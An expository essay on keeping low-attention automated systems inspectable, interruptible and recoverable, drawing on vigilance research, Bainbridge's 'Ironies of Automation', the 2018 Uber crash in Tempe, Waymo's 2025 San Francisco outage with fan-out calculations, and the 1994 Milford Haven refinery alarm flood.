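# Automated systems that need little attention: keeping them inspectable, interruptible and recoverable

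## What low-attention automation asks of people

Low-attention automation is designed to run with little or no human watching in normal operation. The controller of a household gas boiler, for example, reads the room thermostat and the water temperature, opens the gas valve, lights the burner, checks through a sensor that a flame has appeared, and closes the valve when the house is warm. It may do this for fifteen years while the residents hardly think about it. Refineries, airliners, power grids and trading firms depend on the same arrangement at a larger scale. More recently, users of AI agents have come to depend on it too. These agents are AI models with tools that let them take actions such as running code or sending messages.

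People don't need to watch a boiler if it has a few properties that matter when something goes wrong. It is *inspectable* if a person with the right access can find out its present state, its past decisions and their effects. On many boilers, a display shows the water temperature, and a heating engineer can read old fault codes. It is *interruptible* if an authorised person or device can halt or redirect it before harm occurs, leaving it in a safe state. For example, if gas flows and the flame sensor detects no flame, the controller closes the valve within seconds. It is *recoverable* if people can undo or repair the effects of a wrong action without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. A fault that leaves the house cold meets this condition, unlike one that causes carbon monoxide poisoning.

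A *safe state* is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. Switching a system off does not always put it in a safe state. Many boilers keep the pump running for some minutes after the burner goes out, to carry heat away from the metal around the burner. In a hard frost, a boiler with no power cannot keep the pipes from freezing.

### Watching for something that seldom happens

Most large automatic systems still have a person who sets their goals, monitors them and intervenes when needed. This work is called supervisory control. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the move from active to supervisory control in 1970, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of research on monitoring. By then, psychologists had two decades of evidence that people are bad at monitoring.

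During the Second World War, trained radar observers in British patrol aircraft missed more German submarines in the Bay of Biscay the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's participants, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect.

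Researchers still disagree about why it happens. Many use signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a signal. One is a loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression a signal makes and the average impression background makes, divided by the spread of those impressions. The other is a stricter criterion, which means the watcher needs more evidence before reporting anything. Watchers may also stop looking for a while. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, note that recent studies support the stricter criterion and these lapses more firmly than the loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation is enough.

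In one version of the criterion account, watchers first overestimate how often signals will come, then report fewer and fewer until their reports match the true rate. If that is right, people who watch a very reliable machine learn to expect no signals from it.

The laboratory figures could understate or overstate the problem in a real plant. Mackworth's participants had a signal every couple of minutes on average, whereas a plant may go months between serious faults, and detection gets worse as signals get rarer. But the half-hour decline, though common, is not universal. Some experiments with many displays at once found little or no decline over several hours, although participants still missed signals throughout.

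### Taking over from the machine

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the vigilance findings part of a larger argument about the work that automation leaves to people. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect.

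Her argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about supporting. Broadly, the operator must check that the automatic system is working and, when it isn't, take over or call somebody more experienced.

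Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which decays with disuse. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, he makes few adjustments and the output gets there smoothly, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a novice, and then struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from his own corrections. He also takes over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The first people to supervise automated plants drew on their experience of running them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the next generation would never get that experience.

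Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When an alarm calls someone away from other work, they don't have that preparation time, and must either act on very little information or lose time finding out more.

Low-attention automation still asks people to monitor it. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge called it "humanly impossible" to watch for unlikely faults. That claim is stronger than a 10 percent decline in detection supports, although the rarity of real faults makes it more plausible. Automatic alarms must therefore detect the faults, and somebody must then notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a handwritten log does little to help, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Monitoring gets worse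 when a system has run reliably for a long time. Later researchers called this automation complacency, which means checking an automatic system less than its risk of failure warrants.

Her last step would hold even for a supervisor who never tired. When a decision can be fully specified, a computer makes it faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. That judgement is a poor test if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job.

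This seems true of decisions but less true of outcomes. A householder cannot audit the timing of a burner but can tell that the bedroom is cold. Much therefore depends on whether bad decisions produce visible results while there is still time to act. Bainbridge saw that automatic control can prevent this, because a controller that corrects each deviation can "camouflage" a growing fault until it is beyond control. If scale builds up inside the boiler, for example, the burner runs longer, the thermostat still reads twenty degrees, and the only sign is a larger gas bill.

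Strauch's 2017 review *Ironies of Automation*, which reuses Bainbridge's title, describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet on its way from Taipei to San Francisco. The uneven thrust pulled the nose to one side, and the autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft fell into a spiralling dive, and the pilots regained control only seconds before it would have hit the sea. Investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor his instruments. Strauch, who took part in the investigation, also points to the hours of uneventful monitoring that the job required.

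### What Bainbridge proposed

Bainbridge's remedies depend first on how easily and cheaply the system can be stopped. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down, as the boiler does when the flame fails. An aircraft in flight must instead be stabilised, by a person or automatically, and the right method depends on the time available. If a process can run on for several minutes without harm, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. Where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator.

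To help people notice trouble, she recommended artificial assistance, including "alarms on alarms" if necessary, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses more than it helps. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A gradual decline in performance, which engineers often count as a virtue, is a nuisance to a supervisor, who cannot tell when it began. The controller should also monitor unusual movement in the variables it corrects. For the boiler with scale inside it, that means an alarm on how long the burner runs, since the room temperature does not reveal the problem.

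If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the person can follow. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a result cannot find where the disagreement starts. Bainbridge accepted that this may be technically less efficient. Of her remedies, it is probably the hardest to persuade owners to accept, because it gives up some of the speed they bought the computer for.

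Operators could keep in practice by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, by training on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. "Ironies of Automation" advises against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. All this is expensive, and the paper calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

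Bainbridge gave little space to repairing damage after a failure. Little of the damage from an explosion in a process plant can be undone. When a system acts on records, payments or files, more of the damage can be undone, so recoverability can provide much of the protection that fast stopping provides in a plant.

### Information at the edge of attention

Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown, of the research laboratory Xerox PARC, expected computers to become so numerous that many would share each person's attention, and they wanted those computers to stay out of the way. In the first version of their essay (Weiser and Brown, 1995), they suggested that "calm technology" might be the most important design problem of the twenty-first century. In the revised version, *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (Weiser and Brown, 1996), they set the goal of keeping people "serene and in control".

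Weiser and Brown use "periphery" to mean whatever a person is attuned to without attending to it explicitly. A driver attends to the road and the radio, not the engine, but notices an odd engine noise at once. Calm technology moves between the periphery and the centre of attention, and people take control of a thing by bringing it back to the centre. Weiser and Brown's favourite example is the Dangling String, made by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. It is eight feet of plastic hanging from a small motor, which twitches with each bit of data that passes along a nearby network cable. The string twitches every few seconds when the network is quiet, and whirls loudly enough to be heard in offices down the hall when it is busy.

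The string is calm in this sense because it keeps supplying information while requiring very little attention from anyone. This differs from quiet automation, which acts without notifying the people it affects or those responsible for it.

Even so, the two views are in tension. Weiser and Brown held that people can keep in touch with more things by attending less to each, but Bainbridge held that people who do not attend to a process lose the knowledge and skill they need when they have to take it over again. She also noted that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be poor at noticing it in others. The driver in the engine example has the advantage of driving the car and having heard its engine every day for years. The fault also makes a noise, which a compensating controller might have suppressed.

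Weiser and Brown gave examples but no experiments, so their essay doesn't show how well peripheral awareness works for rare and dangerous faults. The string is probably enough for network traffic, where a slow response does little harm. Serious faults need a signal that interrupts people and someone who still knows how to respond.

### Which ironies persist

Strauch reviewed later accidents and found that most of the problems Bainbridge described had persisted. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, airline crews let an automatic throttle control their airspeed, stopped checking the speed, and had an accident on landing or approach. The throttle had malfunctioned in the first two cases. In the 2013 accident, at San Francisco, it had changed mode in a way that neither the pilots nor their instructors knew about. Practice is a proposed remedy, but the airline in that accident discouraged its pilots from flying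 by hand even occasionally.

An operator without current knowledge of an automated system can make a problem worse by taking over. A cruise ship's captain entered a setting into the automatic navigation system that did not suit the sea conditions, and the ship began to wander. He left the bridge to the second mate, who did not know about the setting. The mate took manual control, as people usually advise, but his corrections made the swings larger until the ship heeled 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. The other fallback, calling a supervisor, failed when an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010. Control-room staff misread the alarms for more than 17 hours, and the supervisors they called in agreed with their mistaken reading.

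Strauch added further ironies. Automation can hide an operator's existing weaknesses, and designers add more functions than companies can reasonably train people to understand. He did not expect these ironies to be resolved soon, because no developer can promise a fault-free system, and the public will want a human present until one can.

Strauch chose these accidents to illustrate Bainbridge's points, and they cannot show how many others automation prevented. He also reported that accidents in air transport, refineries and nuclear power had become less frequent, and credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) defend the operator more strongly in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. They argue that most systems work only because people keep adjusting to conditions that the designers did not foresee, so a designer who removes that freedom removes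 something the system depends on. Automating everything and keeping a bored person in reserve is therefore a poor plan. Designers cannot work out from this argument how much attention a given system needs, because that depends on how fast the system can do harm and how much of that harm people can repair.

Four questions help in assessing an automated system that needs little attention, whether it is a boiler or something larger. Who is told when the system acts, and when it fails? What can those people see of its present state and past decisions? What can they, or a device, stop in time, and does stopping it leave the system in a safe state? What can they undo afterwards, and what does undoing it require?

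## Automated cars: the safety driver and the remote helper

Companies that build automated cars have relied on people as a fallback in two ways. During testing, an employee behind the wheel watches the road and must notice the software's mistakes unaided and take over. Once the cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, remote staff help only when a car sends them a question that its software cannot resolve. Both arrangements have failed, the first in a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 and the second during a power cut in San Francisco in 2025.

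### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

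The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted where it would go from its class and its past positions. The radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead. This is what the software then made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
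|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
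| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the software changed her class, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. Without that history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough to build up a little history, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as traffic does. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. Uber's engineers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians.

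The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and even then it did not brake. The engineers had added a delay, called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After detecting an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The car did not sound an alert when this delay began. An emergency was any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity, or a very abrupt change in braking.

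If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Stopping from 44 mph with full braking would have taken 2.1 seconds, so by the time the software predicted a collision, hard braking could only have reduced the speed of the impact, and the design did not allow hard braking for that purpose.

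The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency brake. Uber had these switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory brake avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations favoured the brake by assuming that Volvo's sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre re-created the crash on a test track and also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal. Bainbridge had argued that a failure which develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, but Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic brake and left emergency braking to the safety driver.

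### The person in the driver's seat

Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and forbade them to use a phone. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training in a programme that used motorised dummies as jaywalkers. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

An inward-facing camera recorded where the safety driver looked. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final downward glance began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that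 an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

Earlier on the same trip, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she responded properly, taking control three seconds later. In the emergency, the system was designed in a way that gave her no alert until the last fifth of a second. The factory warning might also have come too late, since it sounded 2.5 seconds before impact in Volvo's simulation, although she might have responded faster to an urgent warning.

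The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and the lack of any adequate measure against automation complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's light supervision of testing. The board thought the high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood had possibly impaired her judgement.

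Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to a single operator with a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars. The board pointed out that the second person had also helped watch the road and reminded the first of her job. Uber had no safety division at the time, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

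The car was very inspectable after the crash. Investigators reconstructed the software's classifications to a tenth of a second, and the tablet's log did not match Vasquez's statement that she had been using the tablet just before the impact. Uber could have used its in-car cameras to find inattentive operators before anyone was hurt, but supervisors seldom looked at the video, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, of whom they dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez.

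When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system alerted operators if they looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept the Volvo's emergency brake on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

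### Complacency in the laboratory

The NTSB explained Vasquez's inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency. It cited, among other studies, an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Forty participants completed four half-hour sessions on a simple computer flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

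After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. They seem to have formed a fixed opinion of the automation and stopped checking it. Even the more reliable automation missed about one malfunction in eight, a far higher failure rate than could be allowed in a car on the road. If people become complacent about automation that unreliable, they have even more reason to become complacent about a car that has driven the same loop dozens of times without hitting anyone.

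In the second half of the study, participants whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. Complacency in this experiment came from dividing attention between competing tasks. Uber had recently added a competing task in Tempe by giving the lone operator the tablet. But the tablet's log shows that Vasquez had not touched it for 19 minutes, and she had chosen to put on the television programme herself. The experiment makes it unsurprising that an operator with something else to look at would neglect a reliable machine. It gives less support to the idea that she could not have watched the road if she had tried. Half-hour sessions may also be a poor guide to months of night shifts, where the vigilance decrement described earlier is another reason to expect operators to miss failures.

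A driver who looks up in time must still work out what is happening. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task in which a computer adviser took over varying amounts of the decision-making and then failed. They measured participants' situation awareness, which means knowing what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Participants who had kept more control over the decisions lost less situation awareness, and those with poorer awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer, which would affect even people looking at the right screen.

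The gaze camera that Uber installed after the crash can show that the operator's eyes are on the road, but not that she understands the situation well enough to act. It is therefore a good way to address phone use but less effective against passivity.

The broadest evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014), which combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took on more of a task, routine performance improved and people's workload fell, but they had lower situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. The loss was greatest when automation went from gathering and interpreting information to selecting the action. Uber's system was well beyond that point, since it did all the steering and braking.

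An owner who looks only at routine performance will therefore keep adding automation, because the drawback appears only in rare failures. The meta-analysis cannot show whether the trade-off is worthwhile for cars, because that depends on how often the system fails and how severe the results are. Its 18 studies, mostly done in laboratories, contain little information about either.

None of these findings suggests an easy way to keep a safety driver alert. Deliberately varying the software's reliability makes no sense on a public road, and having the driver steer more would defeat the point of testing a system that is supposed to steer. A company can instead add people and check on them, as Uber did after the crash, and design the rest of the car assuming the driver will sometimes look away.

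### Who answered for the crash

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, referred the question of Uber's liability to neighbouring Yavapai County because of a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai office found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to WAMC (2019). In September 2020 an Arizona prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers maintained that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday (2023). If so, she was still looking away from the road, but at a device her employer had supplied.

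Road safety campaigners disliked the charge from the beginning. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) described their fear that prosecutors would pursue only the person at the wheel, and not her employer or the company that designed the vehicle.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, even if that person had limited control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the reputation of those behind it. The person nearest the controls when the accident happens is easier to identify, and easier to imagine acting otherwise, than an engineer who chose a one-second delay a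 year earlier.

Much of the Tempe record fits. Vasquez did not choose the delay, the disabled brake or the decision to send her out alone. Her lawyer told the judge that with one employee in the car it was "not a question of if but when". *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. In a critique, Visual Expert accuses the NTSB of contradicting itself by first documenting how badly people supervise automated cars and then concluding that a supervisor had caused the crash.

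The prosecutor took the opposing view, saying that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Several facts support this argument. Vasquez had full formal control over the car, because she could disengage the system instantly by touching the brake or turning the wheel. If the NTSB was right, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The company had banned phones, and Vasquez was paid to do a job whose whole purpose was to protect people like Herzberg from experimental software. If operators had no duty to watch the road, a company could not rely on them at all, and pedestrians would lose a protection that sometimes works.

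The disagreement is about what the research on complacency establishes. It gives good reason to expect that some of a few hundred operators left alone with a reliable machine will stop watching. Uber could have foreseen this, because it employed 254 operators in Tempe and had already caught some of its operators with phones. But a prediction about a group does not show that Vasquez, one member of it, was unable to do her job. Uber can be responsible for setting up its tests so that a single glance away could kill someone, even if Vasquez is responsible for the glance. On that reading the NTSB's findings are consistent, although its choice of which failure to call the probable cause mattered outside the board. The NTSB states that it does not assign blame, but news reports of the plea cited its conclusion that her failure was the main cause.

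Elish's argument seems strongest as a description of the outcome. Uber and Vasquez had both contributed to the crash, but only Vasquez, who had less power to prevent the next one, was held criminally responsible. Punishing her might make other operators more careful, but Uber already had a rule, a penalty and, according to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a poster in the garage that showed a driver staring at a phone with the words "It Can Wait". Urging Mackworth's participants to pay attention had not improved their performance. The changes most likely to have saved Herzberg were to the car's brakes, software and staffing, all of which Uber controlled.

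### Help from a distance

A driverless taxi has no safety driver who could become complacent. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs such taxis in several American cities. In certain situations, a car sends a question to a "fleet response" agent, who answers it, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Because these requests alert agents when a particular car needs a timely response, they don't have to watch uneventful driving for hours, and a small group can serve many cars.

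On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went out across the city. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped before the dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve round them. The company had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*).

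Waymo published its explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a few days later. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes requests a "confirmation check" from an agent before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked during smaller outages. The company said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

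City records show more disruption. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. The figure emerged at a public hearing. People had to move about 60 of the cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed the firefighters on their way to the substation by several minutes. These figures are second-hand, but they don't conflict with Waymo's 7,000, which counts only successful crossings.

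When a single car develops a fault, stopping with the hazard lights on is usually a safe state for its passenger. But it was not safe for the city when a car stopped in a junction that a fire engine needed, or when half a dozen cars stopped in the same place. A designer who tests one vehicle at a time can easily miss this harm, because it depends on where a car stops and how many others have stopped too.

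The city also had trouble reaching someone who could move the cars. According to GSMinfo, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. He sent five messages in three hours. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but the messages, which Mass Transit (2026) describes, suggest that he did not learn of this until later in the evening. Waymo could interrupt the fleet by ordering every car to pull over and then bringing them back to its depots in waves, but the people who could first see the need for this had no direct way to do so.

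### How many cars can one person help?

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied how people control robots, proposed a simple measure of this kind of capacity in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They called it fan-out, the number of machines that one person can supervise adequately. It depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run by itself before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it going properly again. The formula is:

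FO = NT / IT + 1

While one machine runs by itself for its neglect time, the person can deal with NT / IT other machines, one after another, and then return to the first. The "+ 1" counts the first machine.

Suppose a car needs one minute of help after every 60 minutes of driving. Its fan-out is 60 / 1 + 1 = 61. If an outage turns off the traffic lights and the car needs a minute of help after every three minutes of driving, the fan-out drops to 3 / 1 + 1 = 4. Each helper can then look after only about one-fifteenth as many cars, even though the helpers are as quick as before and the software has not changed.

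Longer interactions lower the fan-out too. According to GSMinfo, Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says the delays that Waymo cars cause take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. If a helper had to stay with the car throughout, a car that drove unaided for an hour would also have a fan-out of 4.

The formula describes machines that need help one at a time. Real requests come irregularly, so a company needs some spare staff. How many it needs depends on whether the requests are independent. In an imaginary fleet of 610 cars, each of which needs a minute of help after every hour of driving, ten cars on average need help at any moment. If they run into trouble for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van in one street and a confusing lane marking in another, the number will seldom be far from ten, with a standard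 deviation of a little over three. A company that doubled its staff from ten to 20 would have a helper free for every request more than 99 percent of the time.

A power cut gives all the cars the same problem at once. At a fan-out of 4, the fleet needs 153 helpers. The company has 20, which is twice the normal staff and looked generous when requests were independent. Those 20 can answer 20 requests a minute, so once the queue has built up, each car gets an answer about once every 30 minutes. It spends three of those minutes driving, one receiving help and more than 26 waiting. At any moment, only about 60 of the 610 cars are moving.

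These numbers are invented, and they exaggerate by assuming that the whole fleet is affected at once. They also leave out the effect of stationary cars blocking the road, which puts other cars in more unusual situations where they need help and shortens their neglect time further. Averages from ordinary weeks contain almost no information about such a day, because they record how often cars need help but not how often they need it at the same time.

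Sharing remote helpers between cities would reduce the effect of a local problem, such as a power cut that puts out traffic lights in San Francisco but not in Phoenix, but it would not help with a fault in software that all the cars run.

### After the power cut

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It said it would send the whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This lengthens neglect time in the formula, and is much cheaper than hiring a reserve of helpers for a day that comes once in several years. However, agents no longer check some of the cars' decisions. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that many of the checks were unnecessary, although Waymo did not say how many of those crossings had involved a check. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for firefighters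 and police.

Cummings told Reuters, in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure that companies have a backup for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be harder to handle because it could bring down power lines and phone masts together, so cars would send more requests for help while their connection to the helpers was failing. Information about dark traffic lights would also be of little use to a car facing a cracked road.

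California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for automated cars, said after the outage that it was looking into the incident and working on rules for remote drivers. The problem returned before there was a general solution, when Waymo cars stalled amid holiday crowds on the Fourth of July in 2026 and contributed to gridlock. Lurie then asked the state's transportation secretary for statewide standards on how automated cars should behave in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, a member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews. Pho (2026) reported the proposal in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, cautioning that the standards would do this "on paper". San Francisco now limits correlated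 demand by using geofences, which are boundaries in the cars' maps, to keep robotaxis away from large events, where such demand is most likely.

In all these episodes the cars at least stopped, but in May 2026 videos appeared of Waymo cars driving into construction zones on Bay Area freeways. One passenger wrote that his car "blasted through cones", swerved round trucks and sped away from the police while he "felt utterly helpless". Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reports that Waymo suspended its freeway service and updated the software in a six-week recall to handle emergency closures and construction better. The cars were due back on the freeways around the beginning of August. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that on 17 November the Department of Motor Vehicles ordered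 the cars off the freeways as an "imminent hazard", after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101.

More helpers would probably not have prevented these incidents. Remote assistance depends on the software detecting that it needs help, and a car that drives through a row of cones at speed has apparently not detected that need. Uber's software had the same weakness in Tempe, where it tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting a collision. Even if a car already among the cones sent a request, a helper would have a few seconds at most to respond. The Department of Motor Vehicles can stop a whole fleet, but only after it learns of the danger.

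## The Milford Haven refinery: too many alarms

The power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed Waymo's helpers because it gave many cars the same problem at once. A disturbance in a refinery can also overwhelm the people in the control room. The equipment is connected, so one upset can push hundreds of sensor readings past their limits within minutes, and each reading may set off its own alarm. Engineers now define an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from a person. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, commonly more than ten in ten minutes. An alarm flood preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994.

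### The closed valve

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident and published its full report in 1997. Its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, begins with a severe electrical storm on a Sunday morning. Lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit, which supplied several others, and the storm disturbed units across the site. By the end of the morning, staff had shut down every unit in the cracking complex except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

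In the cracker, the outlet valve of one vessel had stuck shut, although the control system indicated that it was open. Pumps kept pushing liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel for hours. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries unwanted gas to a stack where it burns. The line's knock-out drum, which catches liquid so that only gas reaches the stack, also filled. Liquid then entered the drum's outlet pipe, which failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, ignited about 110 metres away and exploded.

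The explosion also disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn while crews cooled nearby vessels. The last fire went out on Tuesday evening.

The operators had plenty of readings, but HSE found that their screens gave no overview of the process and no mass balance, which compares what flows into a vessel with what flows out. A mass balance could have exposed the valve indicator's false reading, because a vessel is filling if liquid is going in and none is coming out.

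Until 1991, pumps emptied the drum automatically when the liquid rose, so missing its high-level alarm mattered little. The refinery then changed the pipework and pumping arrangements without assessing the possible consequences. After the change, someone had to notice the alarm and take a manual step to empty the drum quickly.

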